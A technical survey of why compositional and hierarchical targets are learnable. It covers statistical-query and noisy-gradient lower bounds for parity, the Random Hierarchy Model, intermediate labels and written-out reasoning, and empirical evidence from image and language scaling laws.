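The statistical-query model describes methods that learn only from averages over the data. The learner chooses a function $g(x,y)$ with values between $-1$ and $1$ and receives the average of $g$ to within a tolerance $\tau$. An average over $n$ examples has a random error of about $1/\sqrt n$, so the usual rule of thumb is $\tau=1/\sqrt n$.

Since $y$ is $\pm1$, we can write any query as $g_0(x)+y\,g_1(x)$. Only the average of $y\,g_1(x)$ depends on the target. Different parities are uncorrelated, so the squares of this average, summed over all possible sets $S$, come to at most 1. At most $1/\tau^2$ sets can therefore give an average larger than $\tau$ in size. For every other set, zero is an acceptable answer, and it tells the learner only that $S$ is not one of those $1/\tau^2$ sets. Finding one set among all those of size $k$ thus takes about

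$$\tau^2\binom dk$$

queries or more. The table shows the consequences for $d=100$ and a million examples, so that $\tau=0.001$.

| Size of $S$ | Possible sets | Examples that identify $S$ | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4,950 | 23 | 1 |
| 5 | 75 million | 37 | 75 |
| 10 | $1.7\times10^{13}$ | 54 | 17 million |
| 50 | $10^{29}$ | 107 | $10^{23}$ |

Each example rules out half of the wrong sets, so the third column is the base-2 logarithm of the number of sets, plus ten examples to make a false match unlikely.

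This bound assumes only that the learner works from approximate averages, which excludes Gaussian elimination. It does not depend on any unproven conjecture about computation.

Gradient descent on a large training set comes close to meeting this assumption. With squared error, the target affects the gradient for a weight $w$ only through the average of $y\,\partial f/\partial w$, which is a statistical query. If $\partial f/\partial w$ is at most 1 in size, the typical size of this average across all parities is at most $2^{-d/2}$, or about $10^{-15}$ for $d=100$, so even slight noise in the gradient hides it.

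### Why the bound needs noise

Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, turned this argument into a lower bound for noisy gradient descent. Their cross-predictability, $\mathrm{CP}$, is the average squared correlation between two targets drawn at random from a class. For parities of $k$ inputs it is about $1/\binom dk$. If each step averages the gradient over $b$ examples and adds noise of size $\sigma$, the probability of a wrong prediction after training is at least

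$$\frac12-\frac{J}{\sigma}\left(\frac1b+\mathrm{CP}\right)^{1/4},$$

where $J$ adds up the sizes of the gradients that training would produce on random labels. The bound holds for every architecture and every choice of initial weights. If the network's size, the number of steps and $1/\sigma$ grow only as powers of $d$, then so does $J/\sigma$. With large enough batches, training can therefore learn parities of $k$ inputs only if $k$ stays fixed as $d$ grows.

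For $b=1$ the bound rules nothing out. This is expected, because Abbe and Sandon proved that gradient descent on single examples can imitate any efficient learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination, even with some noise. The gradient on one example can reveal that example. Averaging over many examples hides it, but *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) extends the result to batches of any size if the gradients are precise to within $1/(8b)$. For gradients averaged over a whole training set of 1,000 examples, the required precision is $1/8{,}000$, which ordinary computer arithmetic easily provides.

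The lower bound thus depends on noise and does not apply to gradient descent in general. But Abbe and Sandon's proof uses a specially built network whose initial weights are chosen to make it imitate the other algorithm, whereas training normally starts from random weights. They conjecture that training from random weights fails even without noise if the target has almost no correlation with a random network's output.

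### Hierarchies without correlations

Cagnetta and colleagues tested whether the Random Hierarchy Model stays learnable when its rules produce no such correlations. We can remove these correlations from the earlier example with three labels by changing the rules at the top level.

| Label | Original replacements | Uncorrelated replacements |
|---|---|---|
| A | ab, ac, bc | aa, bc, cb |
| B | aa, ba, cb | ab, ba, cc |
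| C | bb, ca, cc | ac, bb, ca |

In the right-hand column, each hidden symbol appears once in each position for every label. An input whose first hidden symbol is *a* now has each of the three labels with probability $1/3$, whereas before it had label A with probability $2/3$. So counting how often a tuple occurs with each label no longer helps to find synonyms. Parity is the special case with two classes, two symbols and two rules per symbol.

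Cagnetta and colleagues removed the correlations at every level and trained deep convolutional networks whose architecture matched the tree. Test error stayed close to that of random guessing even when the training set contained more than 90% of all possible inputs. This was clearest for vocabularies of more than two symbols. The inputs had only four or eight tokens, so it is an extrapolation that the number of training examples needed grows exponentially with $d$.

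The examples do contain enough information. With eight symbols and three levels, there are 16.8 million possible inputs. The rules at each level assign each of 64 pairs to one of eight symbols, so there are at most $2^{576}$ sets of rules. An exhaustive search through them would need only about 4,000 examples to guarantee an error below 10%, about as many as deep networks need when the correlations are present.

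Ren and colleagues require the label to correlate with lower-level features. They cite *Noise Sensitivity of Hierarchical Functions and Deep Learning Lower Bounds* (Li and Mossel, 2025) to show that hierarchical functions can be hard to learn without this correlation. Li and Mossel proved that repeatedly composing non-linear functions of independent inputs makes the output noise sensitive, meaning that a small random change to the inputs makes the new output nearly independent of the old one.

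A tree of three-input majority votes shows the effect. If the old and new values of each input have correlation $\rho$, the old and new results of one vote have correlation

$$\frac{3\rho+\rho^3}{4}.$$

Flipping 5% of the inputs at random gives $\rho=0.9$. After ten levels of voting, the correlation has fallen to 0.17.

Li and Mossel used noise sensitivity to derive two lower bounds. Under the first, statistical-query methods need more than polynomial resources for agnostic learning, where the learner must do nearly as well as the best function in the class even if no function in the class matches the labels exactly. The second applies to fully connected networks trained with noisy gradients. These networks initially treat all inputs alike, so to learn the target they must be able to learn it with its inputs in any order. A noise-sensitive function tends to have little correlation with its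 reordered versions.

Both bounds apply to restricted learning methods and need no conjecture about computation. They leave some noise-sensitive hierarchies feasible to learn when the labels are exact. In the ten-level voting tree, which has $d = 59{,}049$ inputs, each input still has a correlation of $2^{-10}$ with the label. About a million examples are enough to detect this correlation, and the number needed grows only as $d^{1.26}$. Noise sensitivity is therefore a weaker obstacle than the complete lack of correlation between individual inputs and the label in parity.

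### Pseudorandom functions

Cryptography gives strong reasons to doubt that any efficient algorithm can learn every compositional target, even though Gaussian elimination gets around the statistical-query bound for parity. A pseudorandom function is quick to compute with its secret key, but without the key, no efficient algorithm can distinguish its outputs from coin tosses. Such functions are compositionally sparse because small circuits compute them.

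If the key has 128 bits and each output is one bit, about 140 examples are again enough in principle to identify the key, because each one rules out roughly half of the wrong keys. But no efficient learner can predict new outputs noticeably better than chance. Nobody can predict coin tosses, so a learner that succeeded would distinguish the function from coin tosses, which contradicts the function's definition. This holds whatever the learner's architecture, even if it can choose its own training inputs.

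The argument assumes that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but that no polynomial-time algorithm can invert. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali showed how to build pseudorandom functions from them. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, since a proof would also show that P differs from NP.

Some other hardness results for learning assume the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted it with a machine-checked proof, as Lance Fortnow describes in "The Exponential Time Refutation", and Anthropic published a separate refutation, "A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT". Those results therefore no longer show that learning is hard. Statistical-query bounds are unaffected because they limit what the learner sees, not how fast it can compute. One-way functions could still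 exist, since they only have to resist polynomial-time algorithms, but the refutation rules out the stronger assumption that inverting them takes time exponential in the size of the circuit.

### Labels for intermediate steps

All these targets become much easier to learn if the training data include the intermediate values. In the Random Hierarchy Model, as Ren and colleagues point out, a learner that sees the hidden symbols can read the rules directly from the examples. With eight symbols and three levels, each example shows one of the 64 top-level rules and several lower-level ones. About 300 examples are typically enough to show every rule, whether or not the rules correlate with the label.

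Daniely (2026) proved in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models* that neural networks can use such information. Each training example has $M$ labels that form a hierarchy of $L$ levels. The lowest labels are simple functions of the input, and each higher label is a simple function of lower ones. A "simple" function is the sign of a polynomial of fixed degree, a class that includes any function of a fixed number of bits. A residual network learns all the labels from a number of examples polynomial in $d$ and $M$, even though the training data doesn't specify which labels belong to which level.

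The network is trained one layer at a time. Each layer's hidden units are random and fixed, so finding its output weights is a convex problem. The first layer learns the lowest-level labels, but its outputs may be too imprecise for learning the next level. Further layers make these outputs more precise until the next level's labels can be learned.

If each label depends on $t$ lower ones, the guaranteed error is about

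$$\frac{L^2M^{2t+1}}{n},$$

apart from logarithms and constants, which can be very large. For the parity of 64 inputs, the tree has 63 labels and six levels, so an error of 0.1 takes over $10^{11}$ examples. This is polynomial in $d$ but far more than the problem requires. With all the intermediate labels visible, each node has only about 8,000 pairs of possible inputs, and testing them all takes about 30 examples.

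The theorem allows the number of levels to grow as a power of $d$, while earlier guarantees covered only targets that circuits of logarithmic depth can compute. Any circuit of polynomial size is learnable in this way if the labels include its intermediate values. This holds even for a circuit that computes a pseudorandom function, because the intermediate values would reveal its secret key.

The main limitation is that every example must have all its labels. Daniely notes that a training image usually has only one label, such as "dog", even if "animal" is also correct. He suggests that people still provide a hierarchy by labelling wheels and windows as well as cars, and that the internet does so on a much larger scale.

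To support this, he analyses a simplified model in which the labeller's brain is a circuit with $d$ gates per level. Each extra label is a majority vote among $k$ randomly chosen gates, some of them negated. If all binary inputs are possible, somewhat more than $k^2d^2$ votes per level are enough to make the target learnable. The labels therefore do not have to match individual steps of the computation, though real labels are not random votes.

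### Easy examples as well as hard ones

Easier versions of a task can supply the intermediate values without extra labels on each example. Wang, Nichani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data*, studied this with chains of permutations. Each input contains $k$ permutations $\sigma_1,\ldots,\sigma_k$ of $N$ elements and a starting element $x$. The target alternates them with $k$ hidden permutations $\pi_1,\ldots,\pi_k$:

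$$f^*(\sigma,x)=\sigma_k(\pi_k(\cdots\sigma_1(\pi_1(x))\cdots)).$$

The hidden permutations represent background knowledge. For example, someone might read that John plays quarterback and that the football game is on Sunday. To work out when John plays, they must already know that a quarterback plays football.

A transformer with $\log_2k+1$ layers can represent the target. The first layer computes the single steps $\sigma_i\pi_i$, and each later layer doubles the number of steps combined. About $kN\log N$ examples contain enough information to find the hidden permutations. But Wang and colleagues proved that a statistical-query learner given only complete chains needs a number of queries or a precision that grows exponentially with $k$. As with parity, partial solutions are uncorrelated with the answer.

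Training on shorter chains removes this barrier. The first stage uses one-step chains that start from random positions, and later stages use chains of two steps, four steps and so on. Wang and colleagues proved that gradient descent then learns the full task from about $k^4N^6$ examples per stage, up to logarithmic factors. For $k=16$ and $N=5$ that is about a billion examples, although about 130 would be enough in principle. In a simulation of this case, the transformer learned the task perfectly.

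Wang and colleagues proved a similar guarantee without the stages, for training on all the chain lengths at once. A layer receives almost no useful gradient until the layer below has learned its part, so the network still learns the short chains first.

These proofs use a simplified transformer in which some weights are fixed in advance to suit the known solution. In an experiment, a standard transformer learned the four-step task from 100,000 examples with one, two and four steps, but a transformer trained only on four-step examples did not.

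### Written-out reasoning steps

Text that spells out a calculation gives the intermediate values in order. For parity, the text can list the running products of the inputs in $S$. Each new product multiplies two earlier values, which the learner can find by testing pairs. With 50 relevant inputs out of 100, the learner has at most about 11,000 pairs to test for each product, compared with $10^{29}$ possible sets if the text omits the intermediate values. Wang and colleagues cite proofs that a one-layer transformer trained to predict intermediate parities learns a parity of $k$ inputs from a number of examples polynomial in $d$ and $k$.

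Poggio states a more general theorem, based on a 2023 result by Malach. Even a very simple next-token predictor can learn any efficiently computable function from some set of training sequences that list the value of every gate in a circuit for that function. The number of examples and the training time are polynomial in the size of the circuit. Poggio only sketches the proof, in which the predictor learns each gate separately and then computes the function one gate at a time. Errors can add up across the gates. With 1,000 gates, an error rate of one in 100,000 per gate guarantees a correct final answer at least 99% of the time.

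After training, the model writes out the steps itself, so only the training data have to contain them. But the source of that data must already be able to do the calculation. For parity, writing out the running products requires knowing $S$.

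## Whether images and language have this structure

The theorems and simulations so far concern target functions with a known structure. Nobody can write down the function that labels a photograph or predicts the next word of a text, so the evidence that such functions are local or compositional has to be indirect. Researchers compare learners that can exploit a structure with learners that cannot, or derive a prediction from a structured model and test it on real data. In both cases, something other than the structure might explain the result.

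### Small patches in photographs

Favero and colleagues tested their local kernels on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 by 32 pixel photographs in ten classes. Each task used two classes, labelled $1$ and $-1$, and between 128 and 8,192 training images. As the training set grew, the error fell faster for kernels with smaller patches, as the theory predicts for a target that is a sum of patch functions.

However, smaller patches may help for a reason unrelated to the target. The theory assumes inputs that fill the space evenly, whereas neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to be similar. Favero and colleagues point out that the effective dimension of such data is usually well below $d$ and may vary with the patch size. We therefore cannot tell from the learning curves whether smaller patches help because the target is local or because small pieces of a photograph are simple. Also, if interactions between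 patches matter, the error of a local kernel should eventually level off, though perhaps only beyond 8,192 images.

If inputs were evenly spread, learning would be impractical even with small patches. A patch of 3 by 3 colour pixels contains 27 numbers, so the theoretical exponent for these kernels would be $1/27$, and halving the error would take 134 million times as many images. Yet in 2020 Spigler, Geiger and Wyart measured an exponent of about 0.1 on CIFAR-10, using ordinary kernels that compare whole images of 3,072 numbers. Those kernels had no locality, so some other property of photographs must already remove much of the curse.

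Locality still makes a large difference to accuracy. Jaehoon Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Neural Networks as Gaussian Processes*, reported about 56% accuracy for a fully connected kernel on the full ten-class task. The convolutional kernels in the table come from Bietti, except those in the last two rows, which come from Shankar, Fang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Kernels Without Tangents*.

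| Learner | CIFAR-10 test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Fully connected kernel | 56% |
| Convolutional kernel, one nonlinear layer | 80.9% |
| Convolutional kernel, two layers | 87.9% to 88.3% |
| Convolutional kernel, three layers | 88.2% |
| Deeper convolutional kernel | 90% |
| Trained network with the corresponding architecture | 96% |

A sum of patch functions with pooling therefore classifies about four in five photographs correctly. Only part of the 25-point gain over the fully connected kernel comes from locality, because Bietti also whitened the patches, rescaling them so that no direction varies much more than another. He notes that whitening may align the kernel's leading patterns with the target. The third layer does not improve on the best two-layer result.

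Brendel and Bethge (2019) tested locality on a harder task in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features Models Works Surprisingly Well on ImageNet*. ImageNet contains over a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. Their network takes images of 224 by 224 pixels, scores every patch separately for each class and averages the scores, so each class score is exactly a local function. With patches of 33 by 33 pixels, the network's top five classes included the correct one for 87.6% of the images. A standard network that uses the whole image reaches about 93%. Patches of 17 by 17 pixels were enough to match AlexNet, the convolutional network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012.

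This success may partly reflect the benchmark. Many of the classes are animal species or dog breeds, which a network can recognise from a patch of fur or feathers, and other visual tasks may depend more on how the parts fit together. Locality also explains only part of the success. A colour patch of 33 by 33 pixels contains 3,267 numbers, far fewer than the 150,528 in the whole image but still far too many for learning an arbitrary function. The patch functions must have further structure, and Brendel and Bethge trained a deep network to learn them.

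### The gap between kernels and trained networks

The comparison by Shankar and colleagues is informative because the kernel and the network share an architecture. The kernel has locality, depth and pooling built in and lacks only the ability to learn features, yet it makes about two and a half times as many errors as the network. Adlam, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Regression with Infinite-Width Neural Networks on Millions of Examples*, narrowed the gap only slightly with a much larger computation. They enlarged the CIFAR-10 training set twentyfold with altered copies of its images and reached 91.2% accuracy.

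Trained networks can exceed 99% on CIFAR-10, but the best-known such results come from networks that first trained on hundreds of millions of other images. A fairer comparison is 90% for kernels against 96% for networks. Feature learning is the obvious explanation for that gap, but networks can also use altered copies of images with less compute than kernel methods, whose compute grows at least with the square of the number of examples.

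Two methods can differ in accuracy even if their errors fall with the same exponent as the training set grows. Bietti's best two-layer kernel misclassified 18.7% of the test images after training on 10,000 examples and 11.7% after training on 50,000, which corresponds to an exponent of about 0.3. If the error kept falling at that rate, the kernel would reach 96% accuracy with about 2 million images, 40 times the size of CIFAR-10's training set. Two points are too few to show whether feature learning reduces the data needed by a constant factor or increases the exponent.

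The kernels do much better on photographs than the theory of purely hierarchical data suggests. On the Random Hierarchy Model, a network in the lazy regime still made errors after training on nearly all possible inputs. Photographs evidently contain a lot of structure that fixed local features can capture, along with any that requires learned features.

### Signs of hierarchy in images

Cagnetta and colleagues used their formula for the Random Hierarchy Model, $n_c\,m^L$, to estimate how many images CIFAR-10 should require. With ten classes ($n_c$), three levels ($L$) and 5 to 15 synonyms per feature ($m$), the formula gives roughly $10^3$ to $3\times10^4$ images, which they find comparable to what modern networks need.

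The agreement is weak evidence because $m$ and $L$ were chosen as reasonable values, not measured. With two levels, the same range of synonyms gives 250 to 2,250 images, and with four it gives 6,250 to about 500,000. The basic model also predicts that the error stays high and then drops steeply, whereas error on photographs falls gradually. Unequal rule frequencies could explain the gradual decline, but they would add more unknown parameters.

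Diffusion models allow a more specific test. They generate an image by starting from noise and removing it step by step. They can also produce variations on a real image by removing a chosen amount of noise that has been added to it. In a tree-structured model of data, a little noise changes only low-level features. Above a threshold of noise, the diffusion model can no longer recover the image's class, which changes abruptly. Low-level features change gradually throughout, so an image with a new class can keep some details of the original. In his thesis, Favero reports that experiments on both images and text confirmed the predicted transition.

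Biroli and colleagues showed in 2024 that data with only a few well-separated clusters also produce an abrupt change of class, so the change does not require a hierarchy. A second prediction is harder to explain with clusters alone. When a symbol high in the tree changes, everything below it changes too, so near the threshold the changes should come in large connected chunks. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in images and text in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*. But many systems without a tree structure also show long-range correlations near an abrupt transition. The experiments also observe the data through a trained network, whose own layers may contribute to the pattern.

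If a model learns the lower levels of a hierarchy first, its outputs should be coherent over short distances early in training and over longer distances later. *How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models Are Trained* (Favero, Sclocchi and colleagues, 2025) reports this pattern for images and text as either training time or the amount of data grows. But a model that simply learned strong short-range correlations before weak long-range ones would show the same pattern.

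### Predicting learning curves from text

Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) base a quantitative theory of language models on that order of learning. In *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, they predict the learning-curve exponent from two measurements on the text, without fitting any parameters to the learning curve. The examples are now tokens, so $n$ is the number of tokens in the training text.

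The first measurement is how strongly tokens correlate with each other at a distance of $\ell$ tokens. They find that the correlation falls roughly as $\ell^{-b}$. A sample of $n$ tokens determines each correlation to within about $n^{-1/2}$, so correlations are visible only up to a distance of

$$\ell^*\sim n^{1/(2b)}.$$

The second is the lowest loss that any model could achieve when predicting the next token from the previous $\ell$. As $\ell$ grows, this falls towards a limit, and the remaining excess is about $\ell^{-c}$. If a model makes nearly the best use of all the context up to $\ell^*$ and no use of anything earlier, its excess loss is

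$$(\ell^*)^{-c}\sim n^{-c/(2b)},$$

so the learning-curve exponent is $\beta=c/(2b)$. It refers to cross-entropy and not to squared error.

| Text | $b$ | $c$ | Predicted $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories, short stories written by language models | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText, articles from Wikipedia | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

Cagnetta and colleagues trained transformers from scratch on different amounts of each text, and the measured curves were consistent with these exponents. At these rates, halving the excess loss takes about 42 times as many tokens on TinyStories and 136 times as many on WikiText. According to the formula for $\ell^*$, however, doubling the usable context takes only 3.4 to 3.7 times as much text, even though each additional token of context multiplies the number of possible contexts by the size of the vocabulary.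 In this sense, the amount of text needed grows as a power of the context length rather than exponentially.

That conclusion depends on the assumption that models quickly learn to use any context within reach. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this assumption to fail for kernel methods and shallow networks, which would suffer from the curse of dimensionality as the context gets longer. They tested it on transformers by looking at predictions from at most 12 previous tokens, using training sets at least ten times larger than needed to detect the relevant correlations. The remaining error fell faster than $n^{-c/(2b)}$ in every case, as the theory requires.

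A further test compared the learning curves for different context lengths $\ell$. The theory predicts that the curves coincide if we multiply the loss by $\ell^{c}$ and divide the number of tokens by $\ell^{2b}$, and they very nearly did. One exception was a LLaMA-style transformer trained on TinyStories, whose curves matched best for $b$ between 0.6 and 0.7. For those values, the formula gives an exponent of 0.23 to 0.27, yet the model's overall learning curve still agreed with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

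There are other reasons for caution. On WikiText, correlations follow two different power laws, and the prediction uses only the one for distances up to about 32 tokens. Most long contexts never recur, so $c$ has to be estimated from the losses of trained models instead of by counting, though several architectures gave consistent values, including Mamba, which is not a transformer. The fit also uses the loss itself and not its excess over the long-context limit, which in effect treats that limit as negligible over the range measured. The experiments reach a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, whereas current language models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more.

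The theory supports a hierarchical view of language only indirectly. Trees produce correlations that decay as a power law, but the derivation uses this decay without assuming a tree. Power-law learning curves also have other possible sources, such as the unequal frequencies of words or skills. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the Origin of Neural Scaling Laws*, found such curves for random walks on graphs, where the data have no obvious power law.

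### Low-dimensional data as a rival explanation

If photographs lie near a surface of dimension $d_M$ much smaller than $d$, and the label varies smoothly along it, learning could be feasible without locality or composition. Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated this dimension in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*. They used the fact that doubling the radius of a small ball around an image multiplies the number of other images inside it by about $2^{d_M}$. Their estimates were 7 to 13 dimensions for handwritten digits, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, depending on how many neighbours of each image they used.

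To test whether $d_M$ affects learning, one experiment used artificial images generated from a chosen number of random inputs, which limits $d_M$ directly. Networks needed fewer examples when $d_M$ was lower, and the number of pixels made little difference.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020) derived an exponent from this picture in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*. If $n$ examples cover the surface evenly, neighbours lie about $n^{-1/d_M}$ apart. A function that is linear between neighbours misses a smooth target by about the square of this distance, so the squared error falls as

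$$n^{-4/d_M}.$$

Sharma and Kaplan stated the result mainly for the number of network parameters, but the same reasoning applies to the number of training examples. The result confirms that a low dimension helps, since 43 dimensions give an exponent of 0.09, while 150,528 dimensions, one for each number in an ImageNet photograph, would give an exponent of almost zero.

Measured exponents have been larger than that. In *Deep Learning Scaling Is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) tested the networks of the time on ImageNet. They found an exponent of 0.3 for the share of images whose correct class is not the network's first choice, and 0.5 for the share whose correct class is not among its top five. These are not squared errors, so the comparison is rough. With 43 dimensions and an error of $n^{-2r/d_M}$, matching these exponents would take between six and eleven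 derivatives. For text, the formula $4/d_M$ would reproduce the exponents of 0.185 and 0.141 with 22 and 28 dimensions, but such a match means little unless someone measures the dimension independently.

In their paper on the Random Hierarchy Model, Cagnetta and colleagues call the smoothness that this explanation needs unrealistic. They also object that isotropic kernels, which depend only on the distance between whole inputs, can already exploit low dimension and smoothness. These properties therefore cannot explain why deep networks do so much better than such kernels on many benchmarks.

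The second objection is convincing as an argument about differences between learners. Suppose we rearrange the pixels of every photograph in the same way. This preserves the distances between photographs, the intrinsic dimension and the smoothness of the target, but patches of adjacent pixels no longer contain related parts of the image. A learner that does better when adjacent pixels are true neighbours must therefore be using something other than those three properties. On CIFAR-10, convolutional kernels gain about 30 percentage points over a fully connected one.

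Despite this objection, low dimension still matters. The exponent of 0.1 that Spigler and colleagues measured for isotropic kernels is hundreds of times larger than $1/d$, and locality cannot have produced it. Most likely, low dimension makes learning from photographs much easier for every learner, and locality and composition account for much of the further advantage of convolutional and deep learners.

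### Does built-in structure still help with more data?

Vision transformers have much less locality built in than convolutional networks. They cut an image into patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, but let every patch interact with every other from the first layer. In *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words*, Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020) compared the two architectures after pretraining on different amounts of data. Convolutional networks did better with 1.3 million images, the two were about equal with 14 million, and transformers did better with 300 million.

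This result suggests that locality merely substitutes for data. Later work contradicts the further suggestion that locality becomes a handicap once data are plentiful. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) found that convolutional networks pretrained on about four billion images performed as well as transformers with similar computing budgets. The earlier difference may therefore have come from the particular convolutional networks and training methods. Both studies used private image collections, so they are hard for others to repeat.

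Fully connected networks provide a stronger test because they have no patches. In *Scaling MLPs*, Bachmann, Anagnostidis and Hofmann (2023) pretrained such networks on millions of images and reached 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, ten points above Neyshabur's earlier record, which used no extra images. On ImageNet the networks reached 58%, far below convolutional networks. More data can thus replace built-in locality on an easy task, but it did not do so on a harder one at the scale they tried.

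*What's in a Tree?* (Das, Cagnetta and colleagues, 2026) introduces a language model with a tree-shaped architecture. The model represents each token by a list of numbers and merges neighbouring lists by multiplying them entry by entry, so the number of levels grows as the logarithm of the context length. Unlike the Random Hierarchy Model, it has no rules fixed in advance and learns its hidden features from the text. Das and colleagues trained it on 529 million tokens of TinyStories and compared it with transformers with the same number of parameters, context length and training steps.

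Das and colleagues found that, with up to about eight tokens of context, the tree-shaped model did better than shallow transformers and came close to the lowest achievable loss, which they estimated from large transformers. With longer contexts, deep transformers did better than the tree-shaped model. At 32 tokens, the tree-shaped model's loss kept falling as they lengthened its lists of numbers, while shallow transformers stopped improving. When they let the model learn which tree shapes to use, it relied mostly on a few, and removing up to 95% of the others barely changed its predictions.

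A tree is therefore a good approximation for short stretches of simple text. The model may fall behind at longer distances because real dependencies do not fit this kind of tree, especially since the standard version uses the same shape for every passage, whatever its grammar. The model could also be harder to train, which Das and colleagues do not rule out. Its success at short distances does not prove that the tree is responsible, because the model also contains several standard transformer components.

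None of these comparisons shows whether built-in structure changes the exponent on real data or only changes the number of examples by a constant factor. In their work on text statistics, Cagnetta and colleagues suggest that many deep architectures may share the exponent $c/(2b)$ and differ only in the constant factor. But they also say some architectures could learn faster, as convolutional networks do when they predict the last token in the Random Hierarchy Model.

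### Exponents can change while the data stay the same

If faster architectures exist, the exponent depends on more than the data. Recent figures from OpenAI illustrate how much training methods can matter. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argues that AI developers should report log-perplexity, another name for cross-entropy loss, as a common measure of progress. With his post, OpenAI published this loss for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of the company's code.

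In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, which evaluates AI systems. They found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. The test data stayed the same, so the acceleration must come from the models and their training. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have badly underestimated the later progress.

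These numbers track the loss by release date rather than by amount of training data, so they are not learning-curve exponents. In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong commenter gw (2026) suggests that two years of research improvements reached OpenAI's models at about the same time, just as the company resumed scaling up its training runs after a long delay. Larger runs could move models further along an existing learning curve, while research improvements could shift the curve or make it steeper. Telling these effects apart would require measuring the loss at several amounts of training data for each method.
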